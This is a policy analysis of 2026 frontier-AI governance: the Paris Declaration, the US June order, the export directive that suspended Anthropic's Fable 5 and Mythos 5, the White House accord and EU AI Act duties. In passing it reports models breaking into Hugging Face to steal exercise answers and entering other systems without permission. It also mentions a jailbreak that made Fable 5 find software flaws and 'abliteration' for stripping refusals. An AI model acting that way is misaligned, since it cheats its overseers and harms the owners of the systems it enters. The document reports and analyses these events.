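The first promise would mostly help governments compare what they know. If a British and a Japanese institute report their results in the same format, officials elsewhere can tell whether a model is getting more dangerous or one institute just uses harder tests. The signatories say the testing network can help with this, and they want a public repository that "could encompass" test methods and results. They focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems. But the wording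 doesn't require an institute to report to the developer before launch, so publishing a comparable result a month afterwards would also satisfy it.

Developers support outside evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate, and the same sentence then adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". For OpenAI, this means continuing its existing arrangements, which include tests by the British institute, but a developer with no such arrangements can read the wording as permission to continue without them. The duty to disclose known risks is firmer, but the signatories don't say whether disclosure must come before people get the model. The same gap let Google defend its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

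The shutdown promise could affect a release more than the others. Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms", such as restrictions, pauses and shutdowns, that work during training and internal use as well as after launch. In 2025 CAIDP asked the G7 for a duty to shut down runaway systems. The Paris commitment goes some way towards that, but signatories promise only to have the means to shut systems down.

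The declaration sets no level of harm at which a developer must act and names nobody who can order it to. Suppose Helix signs and then releases a model that begins breaking into customers' networks. Helix has the working switch it promised, but it can still decide that the break-ins are rare, leave the model running and install a filter the following week. If Helix has also published the model's weights, the switch stops only the copies on its own machines. The promise may add little for most developers of closed models. Anthropic had already shown in June that it could take two models offline worldwide.

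A separate paragraph covers open-weight developers. In it, they acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that alters the weights so the model stops refusing requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open release for research and innovation. The paragraph contains no commitment to act, which may be why companies as different as Anthropic and Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, could both accept it.

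The signatories call rapid alert systems for incidents "essential", but write mainly about the value of strengthening existing arrangements. A good alert system could affect a release in another country, since a government that learns of a dangerous failure in time might ask for a delay to an upcoming launch. Its usefulness would depend on who must report, how quickly and to whom, which the signatories have left for later.

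Governments made one fairly firm promise of their own, to offer confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An employee who knows that a model failed its company's own tests could warn an official early enough for the official to ask questions before the launch. Governments also recognised that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, to protect the people affected and give AI companies legal certainty.

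### Who signed, and who did not

Accounts of the declaration give different numbers of signatories because the list was still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada listed six governments on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The same page included a note that the statement was "being updated". The Dutch list, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, so nine is the better figure for governments. Press reports of six governments and ten companies, including Stanciuc and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), match the earlier list.

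The number of companies is less certain because Sakana AI appears only on the first of the two lists. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Nobody has publicly explained the difference. Sakana AI may have withdrawn, or Dutch officials may have left it out by mistake.

The Canadian text lacks the word "verification", which already appears in the French version of 9 November, so the Canadian page probably reproduces a slightly earlier draft.

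The US government did not sign, although Bessent took part in the talks, and neither did China. Google and Meta also did not sign, although both had sent people to the lunch at Évian. Of the G7 members, the Dutch list includes Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not Germany, Italy or the United States.

Without the United States, the promise of strict compliance is much weaker for the developers that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US government, which has the most power over them, has not promised to set or oversee a standard. Their signatures still bind them politically, and they can follow other countries' standards where they sell their products. BetaKit questions how effective the declaration can be without the two countries that lead in AI, and points out that nobody has explained how to enforce it.

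The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc adds that it contains no shared limits on risk. None of the signatories is publicly known to have replied. Macron wrote when announcing the result that he had obtained commitments from everyone, but one of the participants represented a government that did not sign.

Defenders of the declaration could argue that enforcement is meant to come from national law, and in the EU it may. Regulators there already have powers over frontier models, so a company that ignores a recognised standard may face a fine regardless of what it signed in Paris. But the fine would come from a law that existed before the declaration, and CeSIA's complaint would still hold for every country without such a law.

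OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after signing the declaration. Outside testers examined the model before launch, as the declaration encourages, but OpenAI was already using outside testers. It had given SecureBio access two weeks before the Paris meeting, and the British institute had also tested the previous model. No release has yet been traced to the declaration, which was less than a month old in early December, too recent for much evidence either way.

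### The Dumfries House Principles

A smaller text followed on 4 December 2026. In September, King Charles had brought AI companies together at Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts talks on public policy, helped continue the discussions in private, and the resulting text was released at Buckingham Palace, as the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes.

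*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes ten principles that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped develop. The principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to stay responsible for the most consequential decisions. They are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to the Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

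A company could cite the principle on human responsibility when it explains who approves a launch. Otherwise the principles have little to do with release, and it would be unfair to judge them as a safety standard. They also show how easily companies now go from receiving such texts to writing them.

### Five roles for companies

Companies have taken part in these meetings in at least five ways, and each gives them a different kind of influence.

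| Role | Documented instance in 2026 | What the company can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Invited expert | Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face took part in a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September | How governments understand a danger |
| Co-drafter | Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop the Dumfries House Principles | The wording itself |
| Signatory | Nine companies on the Dutch list signed the Paris Declaration | How strict a promise can be, since a company can refuse to sign |
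| Supplier of model access | Anthropic gave organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos before the US directive | Who can use or test a model, unless its home government intervenes |
| Lobbyist | Hassabis asked the G7 leaders for a US-led standards body | Which policies governments consider |

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explains in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he called the Security Council's expert guests after serious accidents that summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to an exercise, and versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered another company's systems without permission. Altman and Amodei were there partly because of what their companies' models had done, and Delangue ran the platform that OpenAI's models had attacked. All three knew things that no diplomat did,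 but they were not neutral experts, because they had an interest in how the Council understood the accidents.

The evidence for lobbying is the weakest. Hassabis made his request openly to a room full of leaders, although the press learned of it only afterwards. Altman's separate meetings at Évian might provide more evidence, but Axios reports only what he heard there, that countries want AI companies to be dependable partners, and not what he asked for.

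A company can also hold several roles at once. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic advised the Security Council, signed in Paris and helped with the Dumfries House Principles, while governments were still asking for its models. An official who wants early access to the next model may hesitate to criticise a clause that Anthropic likes. Governments that depend most on access would have the most reason to be careful, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

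### Whether the companies should be there

Kirton, writing the day before the lunch, gave practical reasons for inviting the company chiefs. No G7 leader was an expert on AI, he wrote, and the release of Mythos had shocked them all by exposing how vulnerable their countries' systems were. He expected the executives to tell Trump that the United States could not protect its own networks without help from its allies, a message Trump might not accept from other governments. He also thought companies would support common rules because they didn't want to follow different ones in every G7 jurisdiction.

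All three leading company chiefs argued for cooperation between democracies, which Chatham House thought the other governments would have welcomed. It is unknown whether this changed Trump's mind. A simpler argument for inviting company chiefs is that only a developer knows what its unreleased model can do and when it plans to launch, so a government that wants to act before release has to hear from the company somehow.

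The opposing charge is that companies help shape the rules that will apply to them. In July 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the US government was negotiating with developers of advanced models over voluntary standards for releasing them. AI developers had also helped write the questionnaire for the Hiroshima code. In the Paris Declaration, the phrase about "existing practices and arrangements" protects companies from having to accept new kinds of outside testing. However, the drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company asked for the phrase or a government wanted to protect its own institute's existing agreements.

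Évian is weak evidence for this charge. Altman and Hassabis asked for international testing standards and impartial analysis of risks, while the governments adopted a request for further discussion. If anyone kept the text weak, it was more likely the US government than the companies. Still, the chiefs did not ask for an authority that could stop a release, and calling for a forum places very little burden on a company until the forum exists.

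The more serious difficulty arises when governments need a company's signature. After hearing Altman explain a model's dangers, they can write a rule without him, but a voluntary promise needs his agreement, and he can refuse, as Google and Meta did in Paris. The hosts therefore have to make every clause mild enough for the most reluctant company they want to keep. Governments would do better to take companies' evidence in meetings like the Security Council's and do the drafting themselves.

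Some governments can follow that advice more easily than others. The EU can write rules for anyone who wants to sell in its market, and the US government did not need Anthropic's agreement in June. A small country like Arvonia has neither kind of power over an American developer, so a mild promise that the company will sign may be the most it can get.

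## United States decisions on model releases in 2026

Most leading frontier developers are American companies, so the US government has more power over their releases than any other government. If the forums have influenced a national release decision, the United States is the most likely place to find evidence of it. Four events in 2026 provide a test of whether they have: Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, an executive order on 2 June, a directive ten days later that took two Anthropic models off the market, and an accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

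### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a language model that can find highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time hackers need to launch an attack. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of flaws.

The company released Mythos only to the partners it had selected for Project Glasswing. A limited release like this gives defenders a head start. If a hospital repairs a flaw this month, attackers who get a similar model next month can no longer exploit that flaw.

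This was Anthropic's own decision, but the government became involved over plans to give more organisations access. In May, PYMNTS relayed a Bloomberg report that the White House had resisted efforts to widen access. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had become more involved in discussions about the model.

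No formal order is known to have backed this resistance, but Anthropic had reasons to take it seriously. The company was in court with the Pentagon over whether officials could designate it a supply-chain risk, and Trump and his defence secretary had outlined a six-month timeline for federal agencies to stop using its tools. Still, organisations in more than 15 countries had received access to the model by the Évian summit in June.

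No public account links the limited release to a forum's text, and Anthropic's safety policy, which predates the Seoul commitments, is enough to explain it. The release probably had more influence on governments than any forum had on it. Kirton wrote that it had shocked the G7 leaders, and in Washington, hacking ability became the test for which models the June order would cover.

### The executive order of 2 June

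Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the text. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links his change of mind to reported calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

According to Politico, as relayed by SiliconANGLE, the dropped draft asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release, three times as long as in the final order. Accounts differ on whether the draft left room for a compulsory scheme. The Washington Times (2026) presents the explicit ban on licensing as a feature of the signed version, which suggests that the draft did. But Tech Policy Press reports that the draft was also voluntary and that both texts ruled out licensing. This account is more convincing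 because it rests on the wording of the two documents.

The confusion may come from some officials, who publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI" before the draft appeared. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, and neither text would have created a similar system for AI.

The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to early-access partners, which the developer and the government choose together.

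Early access is meant to strengthen the defences of essential services, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Under the order, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, must make it easier for these services to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order's 30 days come before release to the partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The public may have to wait much longer. If Helix, the imaginary company from earlier sections, gave officials a model on 1 March, its partners could have it on 31 March and the public only in June, once the partners had repaired their systems.

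Trump issued the order under his general authority as president and named no statute that gives him power over AI releases. It binds federal agencies, which had 60 days to design the scheme, but a company can ignore it without penalty. It excludes any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If officials discover on day 20 that Helix's model can shut down a power grid, they can warn Helix and ask it to wait. If Helix refuses, they need another legal power to stop the release.

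The order does not mention the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments or any other international text. The cooperation it describes is between the government and American industry, and one of its stated aims is to enhance "our global AI dominance".

The choice of agencies also makes international cooperation harder. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the main responsibility, while the Commerce Department has only a consultative role through its standards institute. CAISI, the institute's testing centre, does not appear in the order, although it had been testing models by agreement with companies since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute can compare methods with CAISI fairly easily, but will probably find that harder with a classified NSA test.

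### A framework that only companies have seen

The 60 days ended on 1 August. On 4 August, officials presented the framework at the White House to companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government had no plans to publish it.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people familiar with the discussions. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers state-of-the-art closed models that present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Companies were to submit models as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies would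 review them.

A late submission lets officials test a model close to the final version, which makes their results more useful. But it also leaves the developer less time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch. The British institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra had the same drawback because it ended four days before release.

During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it. Axios reported that the company's own employees would have limited access. This could matter because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face that summer partly involved an unreleased model.

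Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, even though nobody can recall them after release. Nolan notes that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Including them would probably have changed little, since Chinese developers are unlikely to submit their models to the NSA voluntarily. The exclusion matters more for American open-weight developers, which might have agreed to submit theirs. Some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

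Critics disagree about whether the government is doing too much or too little. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a frontier AI bill, wants a civilian agency in charge.

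The critics all object to the secrecy of the White House AI framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that members of Congress need to see the framework while they consider writing AI rules into law.

The government has a good reason to keep the exact test secret. A developer that knew it could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn from the questions which skills to look for. But these risks do not explain why officials need to hide the definition of a covered model, how they choose partners, or what happens after an alarming result.

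There is little evidence of how the framework has worked since August. Forlini lists three earlier cases: the government worked with Anthropic on the two models it had taken off the market in June, worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and received Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. These cases show that companies were already cooperating. In August, OpenAI announced that government agencies would test Astra, but that could have been CAISI's usual testing rather than a review under the framework. There is no public record of the framework delaying a model.

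### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any power to license models, the Trump administration took the much stronger step of sending Anthropic an export control directive covering its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

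The directive barred every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not bar Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, as it explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had never needed to know its users' nationality and could not sort hundreds of millions of them in an evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

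The directive's precise legal basis is uncertain. Anthropic reported that the government had cited "national security authorities", but did not name a statute. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though the public evidence does not confirm this. The act gives the Commerce Department its main power over exports of sensitive civilian technology, and the department's rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic treated the directive as legally binding.

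The letter also gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces this to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that led the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen it reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

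A ban on foreign users was a strange remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same prompts. The directive alone would have left the model available to Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Anthropic did have an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known more than it told the company. Officials who believe a method could help attackers may also have to act before they can prove how well it works.

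Anthropic also objected that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to every developer, since none can make a model that resists all jailbreaks. Although it had just lost its best products, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted the government to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

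The episode is discouraging for the kind of testing that governments endorsed at Bletchley. In the weeks before launch, the US government, the British institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, none had found a universal jailbreak. These results did not prevent the directive, and Anthropic had no agreed procedure for asking officials to weigh them against the new report.

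### How the suspension ended

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, when a group of US organisations regained access under a separate government approval, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was back on the company's own platforms on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

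The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed a text ruling out preclearance under the order. This was not preclearance in the strict sense, because Fable was already on sale when the government stopped it, but the model returned only after officials approved it. According to Forlini, officials first worked with the company to strengthen its security.

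Fortune (2026) took Lutnick to mean that the work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. His phrase was "alignment across the US Government", which could simply mean that the agencies now agreed with each other. He did not give a test that the next model would have to pass.

The timing supports the case for allied influence. Allied representatives raised their loss of access with Lutnick at the Évian dinner on 15 June, when he could still change the decision. Fifteen days later, the controls were no longer in place, and Lutnick himself explained why.

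But when Lutnick explained why the suspension ended, he credited the work with Anthropic and did not mention the allies. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were also American, which would be unlikely if foreign complaints were the main reason for ending the suspension. The administration had domestic reasons to end it too, because American customers had also lost access to the models. No public document or statement shows that pressure at or after the Évian summit shortened the suspension. A statement from an allied government about what Lutnick had promised, or early access for an allied hospital, would be much better evidence of allied influence.

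The directive's legal effect came from US export law. Anthropic's account of the directive does not mention a G7 code, a company promise from Seoul or a recommendation from the testing network.

### The White House accord

By late September, with congressional elections five weeks away, the government was responding to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development.

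On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the president's preferred term for AI. The companies promised four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models in training and use for dangerous abilities and unintended break-ins. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

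The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The text leaves open whether governments will later turn its measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them regardless. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

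Under the wording quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), an outside auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The auditor could therefore approve monitoring that had correctly detected a dangerous ability in a model, and management would still decide whether to release that model. The companies did not promise to finish an audit before release.

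On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By mid-October, an official task force called the Super Intelligence Force had started work. The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its chair is the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, which gives another security official a leading role in overseeing frontier AI.

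The September text had no deadlines. The task force and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company should have | By when |
|---|---|
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
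| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The December list includes SpaceX instead of xAI, which the September reports named. Elon Musk runs both companies, so SpaceX probably took over xAI's commitment rather than joining as a new participant.

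The deadlines are voluntary too, but they make the accord easier to check. In January, a journalist can ask each company for its auditor's name. After Seoul, most signatories published safety frameworks by their deadline or soon after, which suggests that most of the six will have an auditor. The auditors' work is much harder to predict, since the companies have set no date for them to finish it.

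Helix could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31. A month later, its managers would adopt minimum standards they had written themselves, and the auditor might then check Helix against those. If the standards allowed the company to release a model while a serious flaw was still under investigation, the auditor could find that everything was working as intended.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, makes the related criticism that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commercial auditor wants rules for auditors as well, so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. A company that can choose its auditor has little reason to hire the one most likely to find fault with it, unless customers, investors or officials can tell which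 auditors are careful.

The accord may still improve safety inside the companies. An internal team with direct access to board members could raise concerns that managers would rather ignore, and the board would find it harder to claim later that it was unaware of them. By early December, though, no company had publicly delayed or restricted a model because of the accord.

### Comparing the American and international texts

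The order and the accord overlap in places with the Hiroshima code and with the Seoul commitments, which AGORA reproduces.

| Subject | Order of 2 June | Accord of 29 September | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, unintended break-ins | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, self-copying models and others | Severe risks that each company identifies |
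| Who sets the limit | The NSA director, using a classified test | Each company, in its internal standards | Nobody; "unreasonable" risk has no definition | Each company, in a published framework |
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | None promised | None promised; companies share information "as appropriate" | None promised; companies explain governments' role, if any |
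| Outside checks | Government officials | An auditor or evaluator chosen by the company | Independent testers | Companies explain outsiders' role, if any |
| Who learns the results | Officials, and developers as appropriate | A committee of the board | The public, for each significant release | The public, except for sensitive details |
| Holding a model back | No power to require it | No promise to delay | General warning against deploying systems with "substantial risks" | No release if risks stay above the company's limit |

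The accord most resembles the Hiroshima code in its provisions on testing. Both call on companies to monitor models at several stages for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and to involve independent outsiders. But these ideas were common among AI developers before 2023, and companies had made similar promises to the Biden administration. A drafter in 2026 could have taken them from any of these sources, or from a company's existing safety policy.

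Another possible model for the accord's four layers is financial oversight at large companies, where managers run the controls, internal teams check them, outside auditors review them, and a board committee hears from the internal teams and the auditors. The layers resemble this system more than anything in the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments. The resemblance does not prove where the drafters got the idea, but it makes an international source less necessary to explain the structure.

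The differences are also large. The order sets a threshold only for hacking and imposes no duty to stop. The accord does not include the most demanding sentence of the Seoul text, the promise not to release a model that is too risky, although five of the accord's six signatories had made that promise in 2024 and Nvidia had joined them by February 2025.

The Hiroshima process and the Seoul summit had no traceable effect on the American order or the accord. No official or drafter has publicly attributed the terms of either text to a forum. The best evidence about the order's terms points to domestic causes, namely the alarm over Mythos and the calls from technology leaders that reportedly preceded the change to the May draft. The clearest trigger for the accord was a series of break-ins by American companies' models.

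The forums may still have had an indirect influence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had all written safety frameworks by 2025, some of them because of the Seoul deadline. People who had worked with these frameworks for a year would bring the frameworks' vocabulary to a White House meeting. An early draft of the accord with the companies' comments might show this influence, but no such draft is public.

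### The American position on international governance

The administration prefers national decisions to international ones. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In the June order, Trump promised to work with industry and to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". The G20 ministers' call in September 2026 to preserve national sovereignty is consistent with this position.

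The United States still talks to other governments about frontier AI. American officials discussed access to models at Évian, Bessent joined the Paris talks in November, and the country belongs to the testing network. The administration objects to giving an international body authority over American companies, but it has also avoided some texts that would not have created such authority, including both Paris declarations.

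Some American companies signed the Paris Declaration even though the administration decided not to. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the declaration and the White House accord, while Microsoft signed only the declaration. Google and Meta signed the accord in September but not the declaration six weeks later. They may have held back because of the administration's decision or because they disliked a clause.

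The administration's position has some practical advantages. The US government has jurisdiction over the leading developers, can see classified evidence about threats, and can act within a day. A forum that needed agreement among dozens of countries would probably have decided on Fable 5 long after the danger had passed, or after the jailbreak had proved trivial. American voters can also hold a president, but not an international panel, responsible for a bad decision.

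But people abroad bear the consequences without that vote, so President Macron's charge that the June response was "strictly nationalist" has some merit. Foreign governments had no publicly known role in the decision before it was made. The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, but British users lost access to the model that evening.

The need for speed is also a limited defense of the administration's approach, because Washington could act first in an emergency and give allied testers the evidence within a few days while keeping its authority. In June, the government at first gave even Anthropic only verbal evidence. An allied institute could have used a written report to check whether the jailbreak worked on other companies' models, which was the main point in dispute.

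## Binding law in the European Union, US states, South Korea and Japan

The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 got its force from US law, not from a forum. A legislature or regulator can also give a forum's text legal force, in three ways.

Drafters of national laws can borrow a summit's terms. If a parliament copies a summit's list of dangerous capabilities into a statute, companies in that country have to test for those capabilities even if they don't know about the summit. A statute can also set a broad duty, such as reducing serious risks, and let the regulator accept a company's adherence to an approved voluntary code as evidence that it complies. Finally, a legislature can make a voluntary commitment compulsory, so that companies that once chose to publish safety plans must now do so or pay a penalty.

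### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The strictest model rules in the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Experts drafted the accompanying code of practice on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

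The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces the four duties of a company that develops such a model: to test the model, including by attacking it; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents without undue delay; and to protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises these models.

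A developer can't tell from Article 55 how much testing is enough or when to write to the AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in these details. Independent experts drafted it with comments from hundreds of participants. Model developers made up only 4% of participants at the first plenary, but they also had a separate workshop with the AI Office. Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser, suspected in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the most important discussions would take place in that workshop.

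The code is voluntary, but developers may rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55 until a European standard replaces it. Developers that don't sign still have the duties in Article 55 and have to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign any of the code.

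This is the clearest example of a regulator accepting a voluntary text as evidence, but the text is the EU's own. The G7 offered the Hiroshima code as "voluntary guidance", and Article 55 gives it no special status. A company could send the AI Office its Hiroshima report, but the office would not have to accept it as proof of compliance.

### What reaches the AI Office before a release

Developers have to contact the Commission well before launch. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate an unreported model as posing systemic risk.

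Signatories of the code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, then confirm their safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. Also before release, they carry out a full risk assessment, in which they identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. They report the results to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes this report as due before the model goes on the market.

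The developer evaluates the model, and EU officials don't have to approve it. In July 2026, the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that advanced models "must be evaluated" before companies place them on the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). If Helix delivers its Model Report just before a launch, officials will probably read it after the public has the model. The EU plans to increase its own capacity to evaluate models by 2027.

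### Forum language in the EU texts

Citations in the official EU texts show little about the forums' influence. Under *Article 56* of the EU AI Act (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), the AI Office encourages codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". *Recital 116* (reproduced by the European Commission) repeats the phrase, but neither provision names a forum. The third draft of the code of practice also refers to the phrase, and the ten recitals of the final safety chapter mention neither the G7 nor any summit.

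The wording is better evidence of a link between the Act and the Hiroshima code. Recital 110 of the Act lists dangers that international approaches had identified, including help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list in the Hiroshima code is nearly the same, and both include a warning about a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. EU negotiators reached a political deal on the Act in December 2023, less than two months after the G7 leaders agreed their code. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have written such similar lists independently. The EU takes part in the G7, so some of the same officials may have worked on both.

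Caroli also wrote that the AI Act "is inspired by the Code of Conduct of the G7 Hiroshima Process". Her statement and the matching text make this the best-documented case of a forum's language entering binding law. The effect is limited because a recital helps courts and regulators interpret a law but does not itself create a duty.

The code of practice has similar links to the Seoul commitments. Its first draft, published in November 2024, asked for a tier of risk "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", which closely follows the commitments' definition of a threshold. The final version requires a company's framework to describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead with a model. The Seoul signatories had agreed to explain much the same thing.

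The final code also contains a version of the strongest Seoul promise. Under Measure 4.2, signatories go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have made their own versions of this promise depend partly on what rivals do, but they have also signed the code. The company still sets the criteria for "acceptable", as it did under the Seoul text, but it now has to justify them to an office that can demand evidence and begin a process that leads to a fine.

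### The Commission's powers since August 2026

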